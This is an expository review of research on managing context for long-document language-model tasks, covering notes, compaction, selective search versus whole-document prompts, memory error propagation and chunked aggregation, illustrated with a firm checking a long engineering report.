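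Asking the model how confident it is that the notes suffice worked less reliably than the measured rule. In a test with one hidden fact, five models stopped before reaching the fact in 8 to 46 percent of cases when asked, and in 0 to 12 percent with the measured rule. Requiring a stable answer as well as a confident one reduced premature stops from 10.4 to 3.7 percent of cases on average.

If the new notes exceed 6,000 characters, the harness keeps only the last 6,000. A model that lists its facts in the order it read them would therefore lose the fact from passage 12 first. The prompt for open-ended questions includes an instruction to put the most important material near the end. Raising the limit didn't clearly help. On 80 questions, Kimi K2.5 scored 52.5 percent with a limit of 3,000 characters, 53.8 percent with 6,000 and 47.5 percent with 12,000.

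The firm can't stop its main check early, because the last passage may contain a conflict. It could stop early when it follows up a single question, such as what the bridge costs.

### Deleting text after taking notes

In *The Pensieve Paradigm*, the model controls when it writes notes and what it removes from its context. It searches the document, loads a chunk, records the important facts in a notebook outside the context, and then replaces the chunk with a short placeholder. It can later read or revise its notes.

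The researchers trained Qwen3 models on successful examples by Claude Opus 4.1. With a context of 32,000 tokens, the trained 8-billion-parameter model answered 83.8 percent of questions about novels correctly, compared with 65.9 percent for the original model with 128,000 tokens. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the corresponding scores were 84.2 and 77.9 percent. The larger trained model made about four note operations and six deletions per question, so it rewrote its notes far less often than a system that updates them after every chunk.

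Another test removed the search tool, so the models had to read through the text to find one hidden fact. At 32,000 tokens, all three models found it at least 95 percent of the time. At 2 million, the 14-billion-parameter model found it 84 percent of the time, the 8-billion one 67 percent and the 4-billion one 32 percent. The placeholders may have contributed to this decline, because they accumulate over a long run and fill the context.

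Small models can't use such tools well without training. In *ContextPilot*, Pan, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a larger set of note and deletion tools but only 32,000 tokens of context. Its average score over four benchmarks fell to 27.6 percent, from 45.9 percent with 128,000 tokens and no tools. After training, it reached 69.4 percent. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B improved from 80.6 to 87.2 percent when it got the tools, even though its context shrank from 256,000 tokens to 32,000. About 70 percent of that gain came from a single benchmark, whose inputs average 552,000 tokens, too long for even the larger window.

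### Notes for questions about books

In *MEMENTO*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions about whole books with context windows of 16,000 to 20,000 tokens. The model searches the book, opens selected lines and can write a note at any time. When the window fills up, the harness starts a new one with the task and the saved notes. In the version used for the main results, the harness also keeps everything that happened after the latest note.

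Reinforcement learning alone didn't teach Qwen3-8B to take notes. The model almost stopped using them within 20 training steps, because its early notes were rarely useful enough to earn a reward. The researchers therefore had a larger model, GLM-5.3, add notes to its own successful attempts after finishing them, and trained Qwen3-8B on about 6,000 of these examples before reinforcement learning.

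On 4,708 questions, this raised accuracy from 36.9 to 67.8 percent in the same harness. Most of the improvement depends little on carrying notes forward, since training raised accuracy from 29.6 to 58.6 percent even when the model was restricted to a single window. Letting the trained model continue into new windows with its notes raised accuracy to 66.9 percent, and retrying low-confidence answers brought it to 67.8.

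GPT-5.5 scored only 13.1 percent in this harness. It never wrote a note, and it answered in the required format in only 21 percent of attempts. When Zhang and colleagues corrected for the format, it scored 57.1 percent, about the same as its 56.7 percent with the full book in its context. GLM-5.3 scored 69.3 percent, although its notes met the researchers' rules in only 1.2 percent of the attempts that went beyond one window. A strong model can apparently answer many of these questions without well-placed notes, perhaps by searching the book again.

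### Notes that point back to a page

In *DocAtlas* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each note records what the model found, where it found it and what is still missing. New notes join the old ones instead of replacing them. When the model wants to review its notes, a second model reads a short card for each note and picks those that fit the request. The harness also attaches each finding to the matching section of the document's outline, so later searches can use it.

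GPT-5.4's accuracy on a set of questions about long documents with tables and figures rose from 62.4 to 71.4 percent with this harness. Removing any one of the main memory features, such as the note tool or the review tool, lowered it to about 68 percent. Removing the page images lowered it more, to 65.7 percent. The review tool's effect looks rather large, given that GPT-5.4 used it only once every five questions. A three-point loss would mean that about one in six of the answers where it was used depended on it, so some of the drop may be chance.

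The system's accuracy also fell, from 75.6 to 68.6 percent, on questions that the document doesn't answer. Wei and colleagues think that partly relevant pages make it harder for the model to respond that there is no answer.

For the firm, a stored note might read "northern bypass bridge: 4.2 million euros, passage 112". The note doesn't have to be copied 417 times before step 530. The harness fetches it at that step because both passages name the bridge, and the model can reopen passage 112 to check the figure. The VAT rule is harder to fetch because a search for the pumping station may not return it. Rules that apply throughout the report therefore belong in the running notes, and individual figures belong in the store.

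### Raw observations or summaries?

In research on agents, "observation" usually means the raw output of a tool, such as a file or a test log, not the model's record of it. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025), a JetBrains study, compared two ways of shortening a history full of such output. Observation masking replaces every tool output older than the last ten turns with a placeholder, but keeps all the model's reasoning and actions. The other method has a model summarise 21 turns at a time and leaves the last ten unchanged.

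The agents worked on 500 real software problems. Each cell gives the percentage solved and the average cost per problem.

| Model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0 ($1.12) | 15.0 ($0.55) | 16.0 ($0.50) |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.0 ($0.51) | 24.6 ($0.46) | 24.8 ($0.51) |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4 ($1.29) | 54.8 ($0.61) | 53.8 ($0.64) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8 ($0.41) | 35.6 ($0.18) | 36.0 ($0.24) |
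| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4 ($0.56) | 36.4 ($0.24) | 31.4 ($0.25) |

The success rates have margins of error of 3 to 4.5 points, so most of the differences within a row are too small to be reliable. Shortening the history clearly lowered the success rate only in the last row, by 9 points with summaries and 4 with masking, which leaves out old output. Summaries had no consistent advantage over masking, even though they require extra model calls.

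With masking, the agent still keeps its own account of what it did and why. This account is similar to the firm's list of observations, but it isn't limited to ten. The agent can also reopen a file if it needs the contents again. These results support dropping old passages from the prompt and keeping the model's records of them, but they don't show that ten records are enough.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs (2026)* examines why summaries lose information. Forbidding the model to rewrite old entries closed most of the gap between summarised memories and raw records. Hiding the old entries while the model wrote new ones closed more of it. Some of the gap remained because the first summary of a text already leaves things out.

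Storing raw text preserves information, but agents can fail to find it later. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade? (2026)* traced where agents lost the information they needed. When they used notes, writing the notes caused about 80 percent of the loss in accuracy, and searching them caused only 6 percent. When they used stored chunks of the original text, storage lost almost nothing, but failed searches caused 81 percent of the loss. The total loss was somewhat smaller with the original text, at 45 points compared with 58.

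### How an error in the notes spreads

A wrong observation drops out of the firm's prompts after ten steps, but a wrong line in the running notes can stay until the end. The model may also base new observations on that line, and those can end up in the notes too.

*Reclaim Evaluation (2026)* tests this with a chain of purchases. At each step, a model sees one purchase, gives the running total and compresses the exchange into a memory of limited length. When the researchers planted a wrong subtotal at the first step, the error carried over into later totals. The models could correct it only while the original figures still fitted in the memory. They made no errors in identical chains without a planted one, but the task was simple arithmetic with one obvious thing to remember.

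Errors do arise naturally in looser text. In an example from *Memory Is a Derivation (2026)*, a woman's plan to build an academy became a note that she was already building it. *Your Agents Are Aging Too (2026)* follows a notebook kept by GPT-4o-mini, in which the user's favourite skincare brand became a "store". When the model was then asked about cosmetics, it named a neighbour's favourite brand, although the right one was still in the notebook. A later update deleted 86 notes at once and left five.

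Errors in an agent's memory do less harm when other evidence is still available. *MemDoctor (2026)* planted distorted facts in an agent's memory and found 80 percent of them still there at the end of the conversation. The distortions raised the failure rate by 68 points when no other evidence was available, but only by 10 when other records or saved images still supported the right answer.

However, an agent can carry forward a plausible error instead of the correct version, even when it has seen both. In *Can an LLM dream? (2026)*, an agent rewrites its memory every night. The researchers corrupted some of the conversation turns that contained an answer and left at least one intact. With random text in place of the corrupted turns, the agent answered 79 percent of the questions correctly, about as many as with no corruption. With only details changed, it answered 40 percent correctly. The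 agent often labelled random text as corrupted, but it has no reason to suspect "4.6 million" in place of "4.2 million".

### How often it happens

Most of these experiments insert errors deliberately, so they measure how much damage an error does, not how often a model makes one. Navale's test of failed attempts has the same limit because it started from answers that were already wrong.

*AMBER (2026)* provides better evidence of how quickly notes lose information. It examined web agents that had received an error message after an invalid action. When the model overwrote its notes at each step, the message was still in memory in 26 percent of runs at the second step and in less than 1 percent at the fifth. Some of these messages had probably served their purpose by then, but the agents that overwrote their notes repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for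 agents that could only add to theirs. The messages were lost far faster than the estimated rate of one loss in 2,800 rewrites for MemAgent's question-answering, so the rate depends on whether it is clear in advance that the information will be needed.

No published rate applies directly to a task like the firm's. The firm could measure its own by inserting 20 invented rules into early passages and counting how many remain in the notes, with the right wording, at steps 100, 300 and 580.

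## Do short assembled prompts do better than the whole document?

Short prompts reduce dilution, but the harness may select the wrong passages and the notes may lose facts. Belcak and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether short contexts are worth that risk, using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol on thirteen benchmarks.

They compared three ways of handling an agent's history. With full history, the harness adds every action and result to one growing conversation. With threshold compaction, the harness compacts the conversation whenever it reaches a set length, such as 12,000 tokens. The third is the single-action version described earlier, in which each conversation lasts for only one action.

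### Long tasks with a short history

Six of the benchmarks are long because the agent has to take many steps. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with full history and with the tightest limit tested (8,000 to 16,000 tokens).

| Benchmark | Tasks | Opus 4.5, full | Opus 4.5, short | GPT 5.6 Sol, full | GPT 5.6 Sol, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 500 | 70.0 | 68.8 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
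| SWE-bench Multilingual (the same, nine languages) | 300 | 66.3 | 64.3 | 79.3 | 77.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 89 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 87.6 | 85.4 |
| FRAMES (questions across Wikipedia articles) | 824 | 81.0 | 79.6 | 90.2 | 87.1 |
| BFCLv3 (tool use) | 200 | 62.0 | 62.5 | 39.5 | 39.5 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 184 | 79.3 | 78.8 | 73.9 | 73.9 |

Across 22 combinations of benchmark and limit for each model, Opus 4.5's score changed by −3.7 to +5.6 points compared with full history, and GPT 5.6 Sol's by −3.3 to +4.4. Many of these changes are probably due to chance. Opus 4.5's largest gain, on Terminal-Bench, comes from five tasks.

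On SWE-bench Verified, the median full history was only 32,000 tokens for Opus 4.5 and 18,000 for GPT 5.6 Sol, so with a limit of 48,000 tokens, the harness didn't compact in at least half of the tasks. GPT 5.6 Sol's score still rose from 84.4 to 88.8 percent with that limit, and shorter contexts are unlikely to explain the whole gain. The tightest limits are a better test because they forced at least one compaction in most of the software tasks, and accuracy fell only slightly under them.

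FRAMES, where the agent has to combine information from two to fifteen articles, is the exception. All eight combinations of model and limit scored 1.3 to 3.7 points below full history. The four limits for each model share one baseline, so a baseline that happened to score high could explain part of the gap. Still, FRAMES resembles the firm's task more than the other benchmarks in this group do, because the agent has to remember facts from one text while it reads another.

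Starting afresh after every action worked surprisingly well. Opus 4.5 went from 70.0 to 70.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified and from 47.2 to 51.8 percent on Terminal-Bench. GPT 5.6 Sol lost 2.0 points on the first and 3.3 on the second, where the loss amounts to three tasks. The longest context in a typical task was only 7,000 to 9,000 tokens. But software work suits this method because the agent's changes stay in the files, where it can look at them again. The firm's model changes nothing in the report as it reads, so its notes and observations have to record all its progress.

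Short contexts hurt weaker models more. Belcak and colleagues also tested five compressed open models on SWE-bench Verified, and all five did worse with a 16,000-token limit than with full history. Qwen 3.6 27B lost 3.6 points and Step 3.7 Flash lost 13.4. Qwen 3 Coder Next fell from 53.0 to 3.6 percent, mostly because it wrote so much that it had little room to make progress between compactions. With a 32,000-token limit, three of the five stayed within a point of their full-history scores.

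### Long documents in a file

The other seven benchmarks ask short questions about long texts. Belcak and colleagues describe their baseline as a model that receives the whole text. The short-context agent receives the file names instead. It searches the files with grep, a program that finds lines matching a pattern, and then reads small windows around the matches. The agent relies on this selective reading and uses compaction as a fallback.

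| Benchmark | Opus 4.5, baseline | Opus 4.5, short | GPT 5.6 Sol, baseline | GPT 5.6 Sol, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| LOONG, average score | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| AA-LCR | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| Needle in a Haystack | 60.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |
| RULER, average recall | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |
| Counting-Stars, exact answers | 65.1 | 81.2 | 76.6 | 81.2 |
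| BABILong | 67.1 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |

The limit was 16,000 tokens in every row except Needle in a Haystack, where it was 48,000. Across all settings, the change ranged from −0.4 to +40.0 points for Opus 4.5 and from +1.0 to +30.9 for GPT 5.6 Sol. Belcak and colleagues conclude that long-input tasks don't need long contexts. The results support that conclusion fairly well, but they don't show that a long context caused the baseline's lower scores.

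The LongBench v2 questions concern reports, code, dialogues and other texts of up to about two million words. The baseline's token counts don't match those of a single prompt containing the whole text. Opus 4.5 took in only about 35,000 new tokens per question, along with a very large number of cached ones, which pile up when an agent calls a model repeatedly. None of the other six baselines used cached tokens. The LongBench v2 baseline was therefore probably an agent that also read selectively but kept its full history. For GPT 5.6 Sol, the two methods were almost the same, since the short-context agent compacted only once every ten questions. The short-context agent's gain of 1.8 points amounts to nine questions. This benchmark shows that compaction doesn't hurt an agent that already reads selectively.

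LOONG is a better test. It has 1,600 questions about sets of financial reports, legal cases or academic papers, and the answer usually depends on several complete documents. The baseline prompts averaged 170,000 tokens. With selective reading, the share of perfect answers rose from 38.9 to 53.4 percent for Opus 4.5 and from 44.4 to 51.9 percent for GPT 5.6 Sol.

The agents also produced far more text on LOONG, with 3,000 to 9,000 tokens per question compared with roughly 200 or fewer for the baseline models, including any reasoning. So the agents could compare documents and check their answers, while the baseline models had to respond almost immediately. GPT 5.6 Sol's average score fell slightly, from 84.6 with a context limit of 48,000 tokens to 82.7 with a limit of 16,000. If context length were the main problem, the tighter limit should have raised the score.

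AA-LCR has only 100 questions, but its document sets average about 100,000 tokens, so they should fit in both models' windows. Opus 4.5 gained 19 points from selective reading and GPT 5.6 Sol gained one. Again the baselines wrote under 500 tokens per question. Dataconomy's *Claude Opus 4.5 (Reasoning)*, which uses data from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that Opus 4.5 scores 74 percent on this benchmark when it reasons first. That would close about half of the 19-point gap, although the two tests may differ in other ways. Newer models have since scored higher than all of these. Kimi K3 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1* with 88.7 percent, but that is a revised version of the test and isn't directly comparable.

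### Inputs that don't fit the window

The largest gains come from tests with inputs longer than Opus 4.5's 200,000-token context window. Belcak and colleagues don't explain how they scored those inputs, though their figures give some clues.

Every RULER input was 256,000 or 500,000 tokens long, too long for Opus 4.5's context window. The model still recalled 62.5 percent of the answers, so the researchers can't have counted every overlong input as a failure. They may have cut the texts to fit.

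BABILong has 550 questions at five lengths, from 64,000 to a million tokens. If the questions were split evenly among the lengths, those at the longest length alone would total about 110 million tokens. Yet the baseline's input across all five lengths was 72.1 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 69.4 million for GPT 5.6 Sol. Much of the text evidently never reached either model, even though GPT 5.6 Sol's window holds slightly more than a million tokens.

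The Needle in a Haystack baselines of 60.0 and 80.0 percent are exactly 75 and 100 of the 125 prompts. Such round numbers would make sense if each model got every prompt right up to a certain length and every prompt wrong beyond it, a pattern that a cut-off produces more readily than dilution does. GPT 5.6 Sol should have had room for these prompts, which went up to about 500,000 tokens. But the researchers used 272,000 tokens as its reference length in their cost estimates and may have set a similar limit in the test.

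Counting-Stars uses documents of up to 128,000 tokens and is the only one of the four needle tests in which every input should fit both models' windows. The models had to recover 32 numbers from each text, and their average scores rose only slightly, from 98.5 to 99.7 percent for Opus 4.5 and from 99.3 to 99.7 percent for GPT 5.6 Sol. The exact-answer scores in the table rose more because one wrong number makes the whole answer count as wrong. The needle tests are therefore good evidence that selective reading works on texts that exceed the window, but weak evidence that it works better than reading a whole document that fits.

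### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair test would use the same model, questions and allowance for reasoning in both conditions, and would report results separately for inputs that exceed the context window. It would also give both sides the same tools, because grep finds every occurrence of a name in a text of any length, which no attention head is guaranteed to do. The study by Belcak and colleagues lacks a condition in which an agent has the whole document in its prompt and can also search it. If that agent did worse than the short-context one, the extra text would be the likely cause.

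*Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more tightly controlled comparison. Every agent got the same instruction, book and automatic scoring, and only its way of reaching the text varied. Some agents got the book as a plain file. Others also got an index with a short description of each chapter or chunk.

The index improved most scores in two harnesses, Pi and Claude Code, but made no clear difference in a third, Codex, where GPT-5.4-mini already searched the plain file for the names in each question. Splitting the index into two levels lowered GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy on English multiple-choice questions in Pi from 91 to 64 percent. When given twenty books instead of one, Codex scored 0.26 on open questions using plain files and 0.46 using the index.

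Two short-context methods can differ by 27 points with the same model and the same book, so one harness's success or failure is weak evidence about short prompts in general. These conditions all keep the book in files, so they don't establish whether an agent should have the whole text in its prompt.

### Should the harness or the model decide what to keep?

In most harnesses, a fixed rule determines when to compact the history and which part to replace. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) tested letting the model make these decisions in NOOA, a harness from NVIDIA.

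With the fixed rule, the harness summarised the history whenever the context reached 80 percent of its budget, but kept the original instructions and the ten most recent events word for word. In the other version, the model could choose any range of events and replace it with its own summary. The model was given the current context usage and instructed to consider compacting only once usage reached 85 percent. The harness archived the original events, so the model could bring them back.

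In the main test, the agent answered 90 questions about US federal finances by searching a large collection of documents. With a budget of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 21 percent under the fixed rule and 56 percent when it managed its own context. The difference, about 30 questions, is far too large to be due to chance. The advantage was smaller with larger budgets.

Part of the gap may come from this particular rule. The agent's searches return long documents, and ten recent events alone could fill most of a 32,000-token budget. If a request went over the budget, the harness dropped the oldest events and tried again, counting the run as wrong after three failures. A rule that kept only three or four events might have done much better than 21 percent.

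Other models gained less. With the same budget, Kimi K3 scored 43 percent when it managed its own context and 41 percent under the rule, though it processed 41 percent fewer input tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved less than GPT-6.1 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 did worse managing its own context than under the rule until the budget was large. On 22 machine-learning competitions, which need much less context, the choice mattered only with the smallest budgets.

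GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro compacted their context in 42 to 53 percent of tasks, and Opus 5.5 in only 4 percent. When Devoto and colleagues warned the models that a 64,000-token context was nearly full, Opus 5.5 usually stopped and gave an answer, while the others mostly compacted and carried on. GPT-6.1 Sol typically cut its context to about a quarter of its size, while the other three typically kept between half and two thirds. GPT-6.1 Sol later reopened the archived events after 19 percent of its compactions.

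Models may also shorten their context too soon. Without the instruction to wait until 85 percent, Kimi K3 typically first compacted its context at 29 percent of a 128,000-token budget. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored about 8 points below the fixed rule without that instruction when budgets were that size or larger. They had room for the text they removed, so keeping it would probably have helped.

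Kimi K3's results at different budgets suggest the same. When the budget rose from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, its score went from 41 to 52 percent under the fixed rule and from 43 to 57 percent when it managed its own context. A small context evidently hurts research across many documents more than it hurt Belcak and colleagues' software tasks.

### One wide prompt or twelve narrow ones

*The Laws of Context Allocation* compares one prompt holding many documents with several prompts holding a few each. Each question has several correct answers, and the score is the share of those answers that appear in at least one of the model's responses. The main tests used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

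| Prompts | Documents in each | Different documents in total | Correct answers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 20.4% |
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 25.3% |
| 12 | the same 24 | 24 | 33.6% |
| 12 | 2 new ones | 24 | 39.7% |
| 12 | 24 new ones | 288 | 42.1% |

The paper's headline gains in coverage, 16.8 to 20.5 percentage points, come from using twelve prompts instead of one, with the same number of documents in each prompt. With 24 documents per prompt, for example, coverage rises from 25.3 to 42.1 percent. But the model then reads twelve times as many documents and writes twelve responses instead of one, so the two setups don't use the same amount of compute.

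With 24 documents overall, twelve narrow prompts cover 14.4 points more than one wide prompt. In the third row, the model gets the same 24 documents twelve times, which adds about 8 points simply because it responds more often. Spreading the documents over twelve narrow prompts adds about 6 more, even though the model then reads only a twelfth as much text. Less dilution may explain part of those 6 points. Another likely reason is that a model given only two documents has to base its answer on them, whereas a model given all 24 each time can keep using the same few.

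With 24 documents in total, models with 14 and 32 billion parameters gained about as much from the narrow prompts (13.4 and 13.8 points). A version of Qwen2.5-7B with a million-token window didn't benefit significantly from more than 24 documents per prompt, probably because the search had already put the most useful ones first.

Coverage is a reasonable measure for the firm, since its harness also pools the results of 600 calls. But the score doesn't penalise wrong answers, and a reader would have to sort through twelve responses. For a single response, the wide prompt scores about 5 points higher than the narrow one in the table.

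The wide prompt's advantage was much larger on HotpotQA, where each question requires two paragraphs. With one response, going from two documents to 24 raised the score by 33 points, because a prompt with two documents rarely contained both of the right ones. With twelve responses, the narrow prompts scored 4.6 points higher than the wide ones. Some of that lead may be lucky guessing, since each question has only one correct answer and one correct response out of twelve was enough to score. The conflict about the bridge resembles these questions because the model needs both passages to detect it.

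### Tests in which the whole document wins

Models have done much better when given the whole document than when given selected passages, on texts about as long as the firm's report. Du, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SagaScale*, wrote 1,124 questions about 103 novels, which average more than 250,000 tokens in English and 320,000 in Chinese. They removed every question that any of four strong models could answer without the book, so what a model remembers from training should have little effect on the results.

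They compared three methods. The first gives the model the three 512-token chunks that best match the question. The second lets the model search up to eight times, with each search returning three chunks. The third puts the whole novel in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the models with million-token windows.

| Model | One search | Up to eight searches | Whole novel |
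|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7 | 58.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48.8 | 50.1 | 49.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.5 | 52.9 | 68.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 47.1 | 53.6 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |

Except for GPT-4.1-mini, these models scored 14 to 19 points higher with the whole novel than with repeated searches. Their whole-novel scores also beat the best score in the study from searching, which was Claude Opus 4's 64.8 percent. Most of the models did somewhat worse on longer novels, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy stayed stable up to a million tokens.

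Which method does better overall depends on how overlong inputs are scored. On novels that fitted each model's window, using the whole text scored 4.4 points higher than repeated searches and 10.9 points higher than a single search, averaged over the models. When Du, Hu and colleagues counted every novel that didn't fit as a failure, the average for the whole text fell to 27.7 percent, against 55.8 percent for repeated searches. Because this one rule can reverse the result, the missing explanation in the study by Belcak and colleagues matters a great deal.

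This test has the opposite weakness to theirs, because its short-context side had poor tools. Eight searches could return at most about 12,000 tokens, and the model couldn't search for an exact name or read on from a promising chunk. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and agents have become much better at searching since then. SagaScale shows that a strong model can make good use of 250,000 tokens and that a few thousand badly chosen tokens are no substitute, but it doesn't show that giving a model the whole novel would beat a current agent with grep.

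When selected passages do worse than the whole document, the main reason is probably that the search failed to find everything needed. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested news questions that depend on two to four facts from different articles. Their search found at least one of the needed chunks far more reliably than it found all of them. They do not present their results as a direct comparison between search and a long prompt, because the long prompt always contained every needed article, along with 20 others, while the search had to cover all 609 articles in the collection.

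The firm's harness has a slightly easier search than that one. The current passage is always in the prompt and is one side of the conflict, so the harness usually has to find only one more passage. However, it has to search without a question, whereas the news questions specify what to find.

A model can also work through a whole document without having it all in one context. *Trained Agentic Context Management* describes a 2026 system that gives a model two tools, one for reading a slice of the document and one for handing part of the task to a fresh copy of itself. After training, a Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters and only 8,000 tokens of context per copy matched GPT-5.4 with a million tokens of context on OOLONG-synth documents longer than 40,000 tokens. This benchmark requires combining information from all over a text, which is closer to the firm's task than looking up one fact.

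The comparison is between a model trained for this way of working and a general one, so part of the result is due to training rather than shorter contexts. In the firm's report, one copy would have to pass on the 4.2 million figure from its slice, another would have to pass on the 4.6 million figure from its own, and the copy that assigned the work would have to notice that both refer to the same bridge.

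## What does step-by-step assembly lose, and what does it cost?

When no single call sees the whole document, the answer has to come from what each call passes on. Some tasks need only a number from each part of the document, while others need almost all of the document's content.

### Counts and totals

Suppose the firm wants the total cost of its ten bridges. A prompt with room for three distant passages can't hold all ten costs. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026) describes how a system that reads only the best-matching passages can count far fewer items than there are, if the items greatly outnumber the passages. Reading many more passages brings back the irrelevant text.

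A running tally solves this. *Trained Agentic Context Management* uses two ways to build one. In a "tree", the system keeps halving the document and merges the results from each pair of halves. In a "fold", one agent reads a slice, then passes the result so far and the rest of the document to the next agent. The tally for a sum is a single number, but finding the most common category requires a count for every category.

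The instructions for each part may also have to change. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding the second-smallest number in a long list. Each call has to return the two smallest numbers in its part, because the two smallest in the whole list may be in the same part.

The firm's tally also has to record which bridge each cost belongs to. Passages 112 and 530 give the cost of the same bridge, so a running sum would count it twice, as 8.8 million euros. A table with one row per bridge avoids this and puts the two figures, 4.2 and 4.6 million, in the same row, which exposes the conflict even if the two passages never appear in the same prompt. The table works only if the model matches "the river crossing" to the same bridge.

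*Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tests explicit tallies on 174 tasks that require combining many records. A Qwen model got 92.0 percent right with the tallies and 31.0 percent with the best method that put all the records in the prompt. But 80 of the tasks exceeded the 150,000-token limit and counted as failures for the full prompt. On the 94 that fitted, the published percentages imply scores of about 97 percent with the tallies and 57 percent with the full prompt. For a Gemma model, they imply 100 and 80 percent.

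Counting is also hard when everything is in the prompt. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), the best model scored 92.3 percent on facts from single documents at 128,000 tokens, but 75.5 percent on questions that required counting or comparing across documents.

### Coin tosses and stored records

Belcak and colleagues give a simple case in which a fixed-size summary must lose information. An agent uses a tool that tosses a coin and reports the result, and the harness regularly compacts the history to a fixed length. If the agent later needs the result of a particular toss, it will eventually fail because the summary no longer contains that result.

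There are $2^n$ possible sequences of $n$ coin tosses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, notes of 300 tokens can take about $100{,}000^{300} \approx 2^{4983}$ different forms. Beyond about 5,000 tosses, at least two different histories must therefore produce the same notes, which can't show which one occurred. This limit assumes a perfect code, and ordinary notes would run out of room much sooner. But the number of heads would fit in the notes for any realistic number of tosses.

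Belcak and colleagues reply that the harness can store every message and give the agent a tool for searching the record, so the agent can look up toss 4,012 when it needs to. The firm's harness can do the same with its observations.

This is a good answer when the agent knows what to look for, but it helps less when the agent has no reason to suspect a connection and so won't search for one. Belcak and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out tasks that benefit from a long context, and their agents' small losses on FRAMES suggest that such tasks may exist.

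### Links and contradictions

Suppose passage 75 says the access road floods every winter, and passage 410 schedules delivery of the bridge's steel girders for January. They share no important words, so a keyword search won't connect them. An embedding search for passages related to 410 would probably rank many others about steel or deliveries above passage 75.

One fix is to have the model write down what each passage depends on, such as "needs road access for heavy vehicles in January", and search for that instead of the passage's own words. A second pass through the report makes this more reliable because the harness can then search observations about the whole report, whereas on the first pass it has none about later passages.

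The contradiction between the two bridge costs is fairly easy to find because both passages name the bridge. A harder one might involve three passages. One says the firm has a single crane, another puts a crane at the bridge from March to June, and a third puts a crane at the pumping station from May to August. No two of these passages conflict, so even a check of all 179,700 pairs could miss the problem. There are about 35.8 million groups of three, far too many to check one by one. An index of equipment and dates would list the two bookings together.

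### Missing material and overall structure

Suppose the firm's contract requires a flood assessment for every river crossing, and the report has none for this bridge. No passage is wrong, so none of the 600 checks finds the omission. A search for "flood assessment" with no results is weak evidence that it is missing, since it might be labelled a "hydraulic study".

To establish that the assessment is missing, the harness has to ask the model about each of the 600 passages and get "no" every time. If the model wrongly reports a find in 1 percent of passages, there will be about six false alarms, which take little work to recheck. Overlooking the one passage that does contain the assessment is worse, because the harness would then report it as missing.

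Judging overall structure is hard to divide into steps. The recommendation in the report's second chapter might rest on a traffic forecast that appears only in the ninth, and a model reading one passage at a time can't easily tell that this order is confusing. An outline with 20 tokens for each passage would total 12,000 tokens and show the order, the repetitions and the length of each part, but not whether the argument is convincing. A single pass over the whole report is therefore the better choice here.

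An index of headings also helps with questions that draw on several sections. *Three Sides of Retrieval* (2026) describes a system that matches a question to entries in a table of contents and loads the full pages of those sections. Two or three pages can cover material that would otherwise take 10 to 15 chunks, and definitions stay with their conditions.

### How much does splitting a document lose?

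Xu and colleagues tested several models on inputs of 128,000 tokens. They either gave the model the whole text or split it into chunks, processed each chunk in a separate call, and combined the results in a final call. The table gives scores out of 100 for Llama 3.1 70B. The measures differ between tasks, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Task | Whole text | 4,000-token chunks | 16,000-token chunks | 64,000-token chunks |
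|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value | 15 | 99 | 100 | 91 |
| Find, say, the 5th-largest number | 9 | 50 | 57 | 39 |
| Answer questions about a text | 56 | 55 | 63 | 41 |
| Summarise a book | 19 | 23 | 24 | 21 |
| Name a hidden character in a script | 18 | 5 | 7 | 17 |

Splitting helped a lot with the first two tasks and hurt badly with the last. In that task, the model had to work out from a script's dialogue which character's name had been masked. The clues are spread over many scenes, and one scene alone may fit several characters. GPT-4o mini's score fell less, from 19 with the whole script to between 12 and 18 with chunks.

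The summaries improved slightly, although summarising also seems to require the whole text. The researchers scored each summary by how many words and phrases it shared with a reference summary, which is little evidence of whether the model understood the book's structure.

Xu and colleagues describe the share of the ideal score that a divided system keeps as a product:

$$\rho_{\text{system}} = \rho_{\text{task}} \times \rho_{\text{combining}} \times \rho_{\text{model}}$$

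The first factor is the share of the ideal score that remains if every call does its part perfectly and an ideal program combines the results. The second falls when the actual combining step makes mistakes, and the third falls when individual calls do. With factors of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, the system keeps about 41 percent of the ideal score. Even a perfect model couldn't raise it above 50 percent, because the partial results leave out too much. To exceed that limit, the firm would have to change what each call passes on.

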